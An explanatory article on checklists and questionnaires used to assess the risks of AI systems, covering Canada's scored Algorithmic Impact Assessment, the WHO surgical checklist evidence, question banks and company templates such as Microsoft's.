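# Checklists and Questionnaires for Assessing the Risks and Harms of AI Systems

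## What these forms are and what they are meant to do

Governments, companies and research bodies often assess the risks of an AI system by having someone fill in a form. The form may be a checklist, a fixed list of items to confirm, usually with yes, no or not applicable. It may also be a questionnaire, a fixed set of questions that can take longer answers and sometimes produces a score. Either can be part of an impact assessment, a documented process for identifying a system's effects on people and reducing the harmful ones, usually before the system is used. An impact assessment of an algorithm or AI system is called an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA). Some AIAs combine a form with interviews, tests and public consultation, while others consist only of the form.

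Forms are cheap, they make systems easier to compare, and a rule that no system can launch without a completed form is hard to get around. Critics answer that a person can complete every line and still miss the one fact about a neighbourhood, a law or an office routine that determines whether the system hurts anybody. Much of the argument about these forms is over whether better questions could bring that fact out, or whether it takes people who already know the law, the sector and the lives of those affected.

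### One system, three kinds of question

Suppose a city's welfare office receives more benefit claims than its inspectors can check. It buys a model trained on past fraud investigations to rank new claims by how suspicious they look, and the inspectors work down from the top of the list. The company that built the model is the provider, and the welfare office that uses it is the deployer.

A checklist item about this system might read: "The team has compared the model's error rates for men and women." The team can tick it in seconds, and a reviewer can ask to see the comparison.

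An open question might be "What happens to a claimant whom the model wrongly ranks near the top?" The answer depends almost entirely on who gives it. A data scientist at the provider may write that the claimant gets an unnecessary visit, while a caseworker may know that this office stops payments the day an inspection opens, that inspections take two months, and that some landlords in the city start eviction proceedings sooner than that.

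A scored question might be "How long would the effects of a wrong decision last?", with one point for days, two for months and three for years. This question concerns severity, meaning how grave a harm is and how hard it is to reverse. Another would cover likelihood, meaning how probable and how widespread the harm is. The total score determines how much scrutiny the system gets. The data scientist would enter one point and the caseworker two or three, so the total would depend on who filled in the form, even if the points were added correctly.

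### Four jobs, and what failure looks like at each

People who disagree about whether forms work are sometimes thinking of different purposes. The most basic purpose is to remind people of steps they already know they should take. If everyone on a team knows they should compare error rates, an item about it makes them less likely to forget. A reminder fails if the step doesn't happen, even if somebody ticks the box. Critics use "box-ticking" to mean filling in a form just to get it done, without the inquiry its questions call for.

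A form can also raise awareness by prompting the person filling it in to think of a harm they had not considered. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, think AI impact assessments in general are best understood as a means of stimulating reflection and discussion. It is hard to tell when a form has failed to do this. The welfare office's project manager may hand in three careful pages on fairness and privacy without having thought of anything she couldn't have listed the day before. The item on error rates for men and women is a decent reminder but does almost nothing to raise awareness, since it covers only a problem that its author had already thought of.

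Another purpose is to sort systems by risk. A government with hundreds of systems can't investigate each at length, so it needs a quick way to decide which ones to examine closely. Sorting has failed if the benefits model is placed in the same tier as a tool for booking meeting rooms. It has also failed if so many harmless systems are placed in the top tier that reviewers rush through all of them, or if two honest people score the same system differently. The last failure is a real concern because, as Stahl and colleagues note, the grading in existing methods can be highly subjective.

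Finally, a form leaves a record for others to check. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, use the political scientist Mark Bovens's description of accountability, in which an actor gives a forum an account of what it is doing, and the forum judges the account and can demand changes. A completed form can serve as the account, but it is of little use if the answers are too vague to check, if nobody outside the organisation reads them, or if the readers can't demand changes. Metcalf and colleagues think self-study is better than no study, but they worry most about the organisation that acts as its own forum. Over time it may come to set its own definition of a sufficient assessment, until the assessment is reduced to a box confirming that it took place.

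### Where the forms came from

Impact assessment was in use for decades before it was applied to AI. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, and other countries adopted similar duties. Timing is essential. Under the International Association for Impact Assessment's definition, quoted by Stahl and colleagues, the assessment takes place while a proposal can still be modified or even abandoned.

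The fullest environmental assessments involve people from many fields. Metcalf and colleagues list wildlife biologists, chemists, archaeologists, ethnographers and specialists in how rivers shape land among those who may work on a single project. The developer supplies the technical description, and a separate regulator passes judgement.

Privacy impact assessments applied the idea to personal data with less structure. An agency typically assesses its own effects on privacy and declares its own assessment adequate. Scholars of these assessments saw this weakness. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) collects criteria from their literature, including consultation with outsiders, review of the report by an external authority, and updates throughout the life of a project. European and British data protection law now requires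 a related assessment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), for high-risk processing of personal data.

Human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) developed around business projects such as mines. Specialists go into the field and interview people, but the company that commissions the assessment also decides which findings to act on. Defenders reply that the public can also hold the company to account, by censuring or boycotting it if it ignores the findings.

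AIAs draw on all three. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed that public agencies use their existing procurement rules to assess automated decision systems and open them to public scrutiny. Official versions followed, including Canada's scored questionnaire for automated government decisions and, later, the European Union's questionnaire on fundamental rights. Many AIAs kept the document used in environmental assessment but not the separate regulator with the power to refuse approval.

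### Thirty-eight methods, and a bank of 293 questions

The review by Stahl and colleagues shows how varied the field had become by the summer of 2021. They searched academic databases and the web, wrote to 242 organisations, and found 181 documents. Most of these only discussed AI impact assessments, or used AI in some other kind of assessment, but 38 gave practical guidance on how to assess the impact of AI. Academic institutions produced 16 of the 38, public bodies nine, civil society groups five, companies or industry bodies five, and standards or professional bodies three. They ranged from short blog posts to elaborate manuals, and some were spreadsheets or online surveys.

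The 38 methods typically centred on a questionnaire or checklist, often with a score at the end. Most then covered mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. Human rights came up more often than any other issue, and about half the methods referred to legal duties on data protection. Effects on the environment appeared less often, and effects on jobs only once or twice. Only one method instructed users to distinguish between short-term, medium-term and long-term risks. Many called for consulting the people affected. Few specified consequences for an organisation that skipped the assessment, and most relied on describing its benefits to encourage use.

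These findings predate the EU's AI Act, so the point about sanctions is somewhat dated, but the concern about the burden of assessments still applies. Stahl and colleagues point out that fully assessing everything that contains an algorithm would mean assessing most software, and that assessments may slow innovation in ways nobody can measure.

*QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023), a question bank from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is at the long end of the range. It took 382 questions from five well-known frameworks (American, European, Canadian, Australian and one from Microsoft) and merged those that overlapped, which left 293. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether an outsider can audit the system independently. Some are open, such as how the team decides on trade-offs. Others call for an estimate of the extent of a risk, such as the risk from incomplete documentation.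 The bank has 71 questions on human, social and environmental wellbeing but only four on contestability, which is a person's ability to challenge a result such as a decision to stop their payments.

The bank has more questions than almost any other form, but nobody has to answer all 293. Because asking everything may not be feasible, the designers arranged the questions in three levels, with broad ones for executives, more specific ones for managers and detailed ones for practitioners. In early 2023, they tried the bank on eight research projects. They first studied each project to decide what was worth asking, then chose three to five questions for each of eight ethical principles and interviewed the teams for about an hour and a half. The teams found the questions useful for identifying risks, though some questions did not fit the stage their project had reached.

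*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor version, which has been reduced to 245 questions. The paper acknowledges that yes/no items risk a "checkbox mentality" and calls for evidence behind each answer. It also reports, from the team's earlier review of 16 frameworks, that existing frameworks lack clear guidance on adapting them to different contexts.

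### Impacts and harms

The distinction that Metcalf and colleagues draw between impacts and harms helps explain why context is so hard to capture on a form. An impact is what an assessment measures, in terms standard enough to compare across cases. A harm is what people suffer, and it depends on their circumstances. *Assembling Accountability* (Data & Society, 2021) gives the example of a hiring algorithm, where the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is that someone unfairly doesn't get the job.

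Impact assessment has always had a gap between what assessors measure and the harms people experience. Environmental assessors, for example, measure pollutants in a river, while the harms are illness and crops that people can't eat. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural effects in children.

Measurement is still useful. Stahl and colleagues praise a study by the criminologist Richard Berk of a parole board that began to use machine-learning forecasts. Berk examined whether the forecasts changed the share of prisoners the board released, the kinds of prisoners it released, and arrests after release. The board phased the system in gradually, which gave him a group of cases for comparison. These questions are exact and their answers can be checked, but they don't cover what extra time in prison does to someone the board would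 otherwise have freed, and refining the statistics would not fill that gap.

Some harms can be predicted from a general description of a system. For example, a model that leaks personal data will do damage nearly anywhere. Context-specific harms are harder to predict because they also depend on who uses the system, where, and on whom, which a general description does not cover. Metcalf and colleagues discuss two cases that show the difference.

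One example is Facebook in Myanmar. Failing to remove hateful posts is a problem in any country, but in Myanmar it coincided with a violent campaign against the Rohingya minority, from which some 650,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 Facebook worked with the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility on a human rights impact assessment. The report listed impacts such as the possibility that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, it mentioned genocide only twice and never mentioned the refugee crisis. Facebook removed accounts linked to the military, partly because of the report and partly because of public pressure. Human rights consultants carried out this assessment, which suggests that specialists, and not only engineers filling in a form, can lose sight of a harm when they write in standard categories.

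The other case is a risk-scoring tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether a child will be referred again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studied the tool, objected that neither event is itself abuse. Both are actions by agencies, and the model predicts them from public agency records, such as those for mental health and criminal justice. It therefore has little data on families who have had little contact with these agencies. To see this, an assessor has to know how families in the county come to have files, which is not part of the software.

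An assessor who tests an AI system only for errors will miss the harms it can cause when it is accurate. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it matches the wrong face, but as Data & Society points out, it can still frighten people away from a demonstration when it works perfectly.

Assessors can add questions to a list, but they can't tell whether it covers the harms unless they already know what the harms are, which the assessment was meant to find out. Metcalf and colleagues call this circular problem the assessor's regress. They doubt that a regulator, a company or an outside critic could write an adequate list alone, so they propose that people with different kinds of expertise, including the people affected, agree on what to measure. This is close to contextual expert analysis, in which people who know the law, the sector and the affected groups decide what to investigate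 in each case. The approach is reasonable but expensive, and someone still has to choose the experts.

### The best-tested checklist: surgery

The strongest evidence on what a checklist can do comes from operating theatres, where hospitals count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies, antibiotics within the past hour and a count of the sponges. Atul Gawande, a surgeon and senior author of the main study, said in Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications* that such lists must be "short, extremely simple, and carefully tested in the real world".

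*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group, so other changes during the same months may have contributed to the improvement, though the researchers kept the study under a year to limit that risk.

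After one hospital adopted the checklist, the share of relevant cases in which staff gave antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infection fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Surgeons already knew the value of giving antibiotics before an incision, so the checklist seems to have worked almost purely as a reminder.

Ontario's health ministry later made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption at 101 hospitals (109,341 procedures) with the three months after (106,370 procedures). After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of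 death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible but a near-halving like the one in 2009 does not.

Ontario's teams may not really have been using the list, which could explain the difference. Hospitals reported compliance of at least 98% after June 2010, but Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety scholar, doubted those figures in an editorial covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. One Ontario surgeon said that "Nurses are biased to mark it complete"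 because otherwise a manager would want to know why the operation had gone ahead. Only a small fraction of those invited took part, so the interviews can't show how common this was, but they do show how using the checklist as a record for managers can interfere with its use as a reminder for the team.

The eight hospitals in the 2009 study also had a local project leader, training materials and a visit from the researchers, while Ontario required no formal team training. Staff at the eight hospitals knew that someone was measuring their results, and people tend to do better when observed (the Hawthorne effect). Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them, which would make the checklist look more effective in the literature as a whole than it is.

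*World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, a study of a Chilean hospital where the odds of death fell by almost 30%, suggests that the checklist helps most where care has not yet reached a high standard. The 2009 figures partly fit this, since deaths fell significantly at the poorer sites but not at the richer ones. However, complications fell significantly at both, so the starting standard of care can't fully explain the results.

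Later results have not settled the question. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, reports that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths in Scotland, with no such trend among non-surgical patients. But the Scottish checklist was one part of a national safety programme. Several of the researchers behind the 2009 study have since moved towards doing more than handing out the list. *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2017) describes their twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina, which they built on the view that the checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave.

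## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated government decisions

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), mainly to sort automated systems by risk. A department's staff must fill it in before the department lets software make or support a decision about a person or a business, such as whether to grant a visa. The answers produce a score, which puts the system in one of four levels. The level determines who reviews the system, who approves it, and whether a human has to make the final decision.

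The duty comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the government launched in March 2019 and applied to all new systems from April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive also covers software that only assists an official who makes the final decision, according to its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A federal version of the welfare office's fraud model would therefore need an AIA, even though inspectors decide what to do about each claim.

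### How the score works

As of May 2026, the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Secretariat supports the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that sets rules for the federal administration.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
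| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

The impact area covers effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment, along with how long those effects last and whether they are reversible. The data area includes whether the system uses personal information and how secret its data is. A department earns mitigation points for measures such as consulting people, keeping an audit trail and giving clients a way to challenge a decision.

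The tool adds up the risk points to get a raw impact score. If the department has at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off that score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

The table below shows some of the requirements for each level. They come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments that the government adopted in June 2025.

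| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system can decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system can decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

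The rule about human decisions predates the draft, since *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites it from the directive as amended in 2023. From Level II upwards, the draft also requires departments to give people reasons when refusing them a benefit or service. Departments must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for assessing how a project affects people of different genders, ages, races and other factors. At Levels III and IV, staff need recurring training that covers the system's technical side.

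A department should complete the AIA at the start of design and again before launch, to check that its answers describe the system it built. It then has to publish the second version, in English and French, on the government's open data portal. It also has to review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required these reviews.

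### What a few points can change

Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 90. Dividing by 169 gives 53%, which is Level III. A human must therefore make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's top civil servant, must approve the system.

If the department has 61 mitigation points, or 79% of the maximum, the score doesn't change. One more point brings it to just over 80%, and the tool then deducts 15% of the raw score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. At that level, a human no longer has to make the decision, and a less senior official can approve the system.

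The deduction can also lower a system from Level IV, which needs the approval of the Treasury Board's ministers, to Level III, which a civil servant can approve. For example, a raw score of 140 falls from 83% to 70%.

It makes sense to give departments credit for safeguards, but the credit is all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets the same deduction as one with none. Nor does it have to consult anybody to qualify. Consultations are worth only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could get zero for them and still reach 87%. (The directive separately requires it to consult its own lawyers.)

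The weights on the risk side can also produce odd results. A system with all 52 points for impact and none anywhere else would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score exactly this way, since one with severe effects on people will usually also get points for the kind of decision it supports and for using personal information. But even with all the impact points, a system would need about 35 points from other areas to reach Level III. A system with the maximum for data and nothing for impact would score 33%, slightly higher than the one with only impact points.

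Unknown answers are a more practical problem because they will be common early in a project. The Secretariat tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. For example, a team that doesn't know how long the effects of a decision last would have to select the option that they "are most likely to be brief". If the team behind the 90-point system couldn't answer questions worth five of its points, the raw score would be 85, or 50%, and the system would drop to Level II without any mitigation.

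The welfare office's data scientist thought that a wrong fraud flag meant only an unnecessary visit, and that mistake would have lowered the score. Under this instruction, admitting that she didn't know would also lower it.

A 2025 revision partly addressed this. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes an "unsure" option for whether the training data represents the clients and whether it contains biases that could lead to discrimination, and an "unknown" option for the share of clients the system will apply to. Teams that choose these options have to explain why they don't know. The document doesn't show how many points the options carry, and the questions on rights, health, economic interests and duration have no such option. It would be better to give an unknown answer the highest score until somebody finds out, so that the team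 has a reason to ask.

### Rights in a single total

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) objects that the tool's weights and thresholds are unexplained and that the tool combines different rights into one total. Mantelero is a legal scholar who has proposed his own template for assessing fundamental rights. He was criticizing an earlier version with different point counts, but both objections still apply to the current one.

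The Secretariat says each question's weight depends on the level of risk it introduces or mitigates. It doesn't explain how those levels were set, why data should be worth more than impact, or why the mitigation threshold is 80% and the deduction 15%. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether these numbers are reasonable.

The team gives a single rating for effects on "equality, dignity, privacy, and autonomy", so a system that exposes people's medical records and one that treats women worse than men could get the same rating. The tool then adds this rating to points for unrelated matters, such as whether the system connects to other IT systems. A low total can therefore hide a grave effect on one right. Legally, a department usually can't justify discrimination on the grounds that its data was unclassified.

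The total score seems meant only to decide how much scrutiny a system gets, and a defender could argue that lawyers still have to judge whether the system is legal. World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, describes the same purpose, with more points meaning a higher level of risk and stricter requirements. It also warns that people can misread scores from such tools, especially where documentation and guidance are poor. Even if the total only sets the level of scrutiny, it still has to put dangerous systems in the right group. The government could fix much of this without hiring any experts, by placing any system with a "very high" rating on rights in Level III or above, whatever its total.

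The 2025 revision does address another criticism. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined a completed AIA for a tool that assesses employee reviews. It found that some questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, allowed only a yes or no answer, and that the AIA contained little about the training data beyond its general type. The question about stakes no longer appears in the risk sections. Teams must now explain their ratings for each kind of impact, including which human rights frameworks they considered. They must also describe how they checked the training data for bias and say whether they looked for variables that could be proxies for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can be for race.

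These explanations make a rating such as "little to no impact" easier to challenge, because readers can judge whether the reason for it is sound.

### The visa assessment and the people waiting

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort visitor visa applications made from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's published AIA and an expert review of the model with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

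The model is a decision tree, a series of branching rules that a person can follow. It sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find an applicant eligible, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer still checks each eligible applicant for other reasons to refuse entry and makes the final decision. Officers don't see the triage rules or the model's analysis, which is meant to keep the model from influencing them.

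The system scored Level II on the AIA. The department rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the system only triages applications, automates only favourable findings and follows the relevant law. The department also treated refusals as reversible.

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by topic, then closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total. Many of these posts were about waiting. One person wrote that the processing time had gone from around 210 days to over 390. Another had applied unsuccessfully for visas for her parents and brother, and then found out she was pregnant. She wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but worried that a second refusal would hurt their chances later.

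A new application can't bring the parents to a birth that has already happened, even though the department is right that an applicant can apply again after a refusal. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment misses the harm caused by delay. They also point out that faster processing for routine applications mostly helps people whose cases were already easy, while those with complicated cases keep waiting.

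Applicants also wondered whether their nationality, or holding a visa from another country, affected how the department handled their case. The AIA discusses testing for gender bias, but according to Das and colleagues it contains little about nationality or wealth, which were among applicants' biggest worries.

The posts are weak evidence about the model. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and they rarely mentioned the algorithm. The posts don't show that the model delayed anyone, and it may have shortened the wait even for complicated cases by saving officers' time. Some of the harshest stories are about refusals, which the model can't issue. Immigration lawyers have also complained about generic refusals, but their complaints concern Chinook, an Excel-based tool the same department uses to summarise applications.

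The department could settle the point about delay by comparing waiting times in each tier before and after it introduced the model. Another question would help here, such as "How will the system change waiting times for applications that it does not fast-track?" The staff who run the visa programme could answer it from their records.

The 2025 wording already comes close. One question is whether some groups will experience the most significant negative impacts, and another is whether not being subject to the tool could harm people. The second seems well suited to a system that fast-tracks some applications, but it applies only where a system covers less than 100% of clients. A department that counted every sorted application as subject to the tool would not have to answer it.

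Even if the waiting times were known, somebody would have to decide the rating by judging whether an extra three months is a minor inconvenience or a serious harm, which depends on why people are travelling. The AIA records that the department consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, so it had access to people who could have told it this. However, the AIA also states repeatedly that many of the documents behind its answers, on matters such as bias testing and data quality, are not public, so readers can see that the department did the work but can't check it.

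### When a human makes the decision

The immigration department reasoned in much the same way about facial recognition, which it uses to compare a passport applicant's photo with earlier ones and to catch people who apply for several passports. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* reports that an AIA found little to no effect on clients' rights, health or economic interests, because the system doesn't decide whether to issue a passport. If a photo doesn't match, an officer reviews the application. The government's open data portal lists the assessment's release date as August 2025.

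It isn't clear whether the team should rate the impact of the decision or of the system. The 2025 wording asks about the impacts "that the decision could have" on rights and freedoms. A decision to refuse someone a passport can stop them from travelling abroad, which sounds like a high impact. But the Secretariat's guidance describes the same area as covering impacts that "the system" may have, and on that reading a manual check by an officer is a good reason for a lower rating. Two careful officials could therefore give different answers. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported a similar objection from early critics, that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

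Clearer wording would fix the ambiguity, but the team still wouldn't know how much protection the officer provides. That depends on how often the system fails to match a genuine photo, whether it fails more often for some groups, how long the manual check takes, and whether officers treat a mismatch as a routine problem or as a sign of fraud. The team can answer the first two questions by testing the system, but the others require someone who knows how the passport office works.

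The reasoning matters beyond passports. The directive covers software that assists officials because such software can affect their decisions. If the presence of an official were enough to justify "little to no impact", most of these systems would rate low on the questions that concern people most directly.

### The lawyers and reviewers around the form

The best defence of the Canadian approach is that it does not rely on the questionnaire alone. Departments must consult their legal services from the concept stage, whatever the system's impact level. The Secretariat's guidance recommends that a multidisciplinary team complete the questionnaire, and it directs teams to privacy officials and specialists in diversity and inclusion. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that systems at Levels II, III and IV must have a peer review, and departments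 must publish either the review or a plain-language summary.

Few other governments publish this much. The questionnaire has an open licence, so anyone can reuse it or try out different answers, and the completed forms are online. Das and colleagues could criticise the visa assessment only because the department had published it. A consultant's private memo might have been a better assessment, but nobody outside the department could have checked it for mistakes.

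The National Research Council, a federal research body, peer reviewed the visa model and gave useful technical advice. Its reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear", supported retraining the model every three months, and recommended experimenting with more complex types of model. The department kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain, a sensible choice for a system that affects people's travel. The reviewers mainly evaluated the modelling rather than how officers make decisions, so they were unlikely to notice a problem with delayed family visits.

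Part of the problem is that, under the 2024 draft, reviewers of a Level II or III system don't need to know anything about the people affected. The department needs at least one reviewer, who can be a government expert, a professor, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation or a contractor with a relevant specialism. The Gender-based Analysis Plus gives more attention to the people affected, since staff have to assess the likely effect of the final decision on different groups, cite data where they can, and identify where data is missing.

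The 2023 directive required departments to have experts review the system, and the draft would extend that review to the AIA and its supporting documents. A reviewer could then question a rating of "little to no impact" as well as the choice of model. Departments would also have to record complaints from clients, unexpected impacts and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. This would let the people affected contribute what they know, but only after the system had started to affect them.

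Sorting systems by score keeps down the cost of expert review, but the score then determines which systems the experts see. A Level I system needs neither a peer review nor a Gender-based Analysis Plus. If a team scores its system too low because it doesn't know how the decision affects people, it may never meet the reviewers who could have pointed this out. The department's lawyers would still see the project, but they may be looking for legal risks rather than problems such as a payment that stops two months too early.

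Fully reviewing a small random sample of Level I systems would show how often the questionnaire misses something serious, and would take far less work than reviewing every system.

### Reviews, compliance and the AI register

The government revised the directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025. For the third review, in 2022, officials consulted more than 30 groups, including universities, unions and the Canadian Human Rights Commission. In *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed problems with the directive's scope, peer reviews, explanations to clients and the timing of publication, among others. The April 2023 amendments extended the directive to internal services, so it also protects government employees. They also required departments to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launch, and added questions about the reasons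 for automation and the effects on people with disabilities.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's summary also lists the groups' requests for later reviews. They wanted a public register of automated decision systems, stronger oversight, better AIAs that were easier to find, and more attention to human rights. The government has since acted on several of these requests. The 2024 draft added human rights to the testing and monitoring requirements, and the government published a register of its AI systems in November 2025. The groups also asked it to examine whether the existing requirements were effective. The government's list of milestones up to November 2025 includes several guides and amendments, but no study of whether the AIA had led departments to change or abandon a system. Such a study would be more useful than adding more questions to the AIA.

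Compliance was slow at first. Research Money cited a report in the Globe and Mail newspaper that departments had submitted only one AIA, from the Treasury Board itself. The Board replied that departments were responsible for publishing their own assessments and that more would follow. Departments later published more, including those for visas and passports. But requiring publication isn't enough to expose a department that never filled in the form, because the public doesn't know which systems are missing.

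The register should make this easier to check. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, which come from 42 federal bodies. The Canadian government has more than 200 departments and agencies, though many of those not in the register may have no AI systems to report. About 86% of the systems are for internal use, such as drafting text or searching documents, and 21.4% use personal information.

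The difference between the 409 systems in the register and the number of published AIAs doesn't measure non-compliance, because many of the systems don't make or support decisions about a client, and 44% were still in development. The register may also be incomplete, since officials compiled it from existing sources, including the AIAs themselves, answers to questions in Parliament and access to information requests. They call it an early version for gathering feedback.

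The entries contain little about how people work with the systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues found that departments rarely described how they trained staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Many entries didn't mention uncertainty, even for tasks such as classification and summarising, where errors are expected. For almost a quarter of the systems, the department didn't specify the data used. Some of this information may exist in other documents, and a short register entry can't hold everything. But the human decision-maker is the main protection that a Level III score adds, and the visa and passport assessments both relied on an officer's involvement to justify a low rating. To judge how much protection that officer provides, an outsider would need to know what training the officer gets, how much time the officer has for each case, and how often the officer disagrees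 with the system.

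## Impact assessment forms inside technology companies

A technology company that assesses its own products usually writes the form, fills it in, reviews the answers and keeps them private, whereas a Canadian department has to use the Treasury Board Secretariat's form and publish its answers. The people answering for a company have a big advantage because they built the system and know how it works, but they may know much less about the people it affects.

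### A checklist that engineers helped to design

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) presents a checklist for reducing unfairness in AI systems, which the researchers designed with 48 product managers, data scientists, designers and others from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews, drafted a list, and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops. The study predates ChatGPT and describes fairness work that had hardly any formal process, so its picture of the industry is out of date, though its explanation of why people ignore forms is less dated.

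Participants said that fairness got attention when somebody on the team happened to care about it. One described having to be "this annoying squeaky wheel" because the schedule included no step for raising objections, and others worried that speaking up could hurt their careers. A checklist appealed to them partly because it would make raising the subject a normal part of the job. Surgical checklists similarly made nurses feel more able to raise safety concerns. Even a mediocre checklist can make it easier to speak up, as long as managers take it seriously.

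They also wanted a checklist that fitted existing pauses in the work, included worked examples, and could be adapted by each team. Unadapted checklists had already caused problems in aviation. Madaio and colleagues cite research on a series of crashes in the 1980s, which found that aircraft manufacturers often wrote the cockpit checklists and airlines seldom changed them to suit their own crews. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or combined several, and missed critical steps.

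Participants expected people in their own companies to game a fairness checklist. One said that a team could meet a required number without making the product any fairer. Another said that product managers are rewarded for appearing to have done the right thing.

The researchers left out numerical thresholds. Most AI ethics checklists at the time consisted of yes-or-no questions, which work well for steps that everyone agrees on. Fairness has few such steps, so the researchers looked to structural engineering, where a checklist can confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks. One item has the team examine the system's purpose for possible harms to each group of people and weigh those harms against the benefits. A team can't complete this item meaningfully without a conversation, but it could still tick the box without having one.

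The list also includes consulting people from the affected groups at every stage of development. Most participants agreed that this mattered but expected to struggle with it because they lacked the money, the time or a method. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a researcher on a predictive policing system who interviews the police officers who use it but never speaks to the residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol.

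### Microsoft's template, step by step

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a 17-page document of mostly open questions, with no total score. In its guide to the template, Microsoft tells teams to use it as a chance to pause, discuss the questions with colleagues who have different expertise, and write down the highlights.

The team first describes the system, its purpose, and the countries and languages it will cover. It then lists the intended uses, specifying for each who will use the system, for what task, and where. The team must complete the next part of the form separately for each use, which is a good way to look for harms specific to a context.

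For each use, the team explains why the system suits the problem and lists the stakeholders in a table, with the possible benefits and harms for each. It names the people who will oversee the system, those who will use its output to make decisions, and those the decisions are about. It considers which demographic groups might get worse service, get fewer resources or opportunities, or be stereotyped. It also picks a description of how much control humans have, from responding only to system alerts to approving every action.

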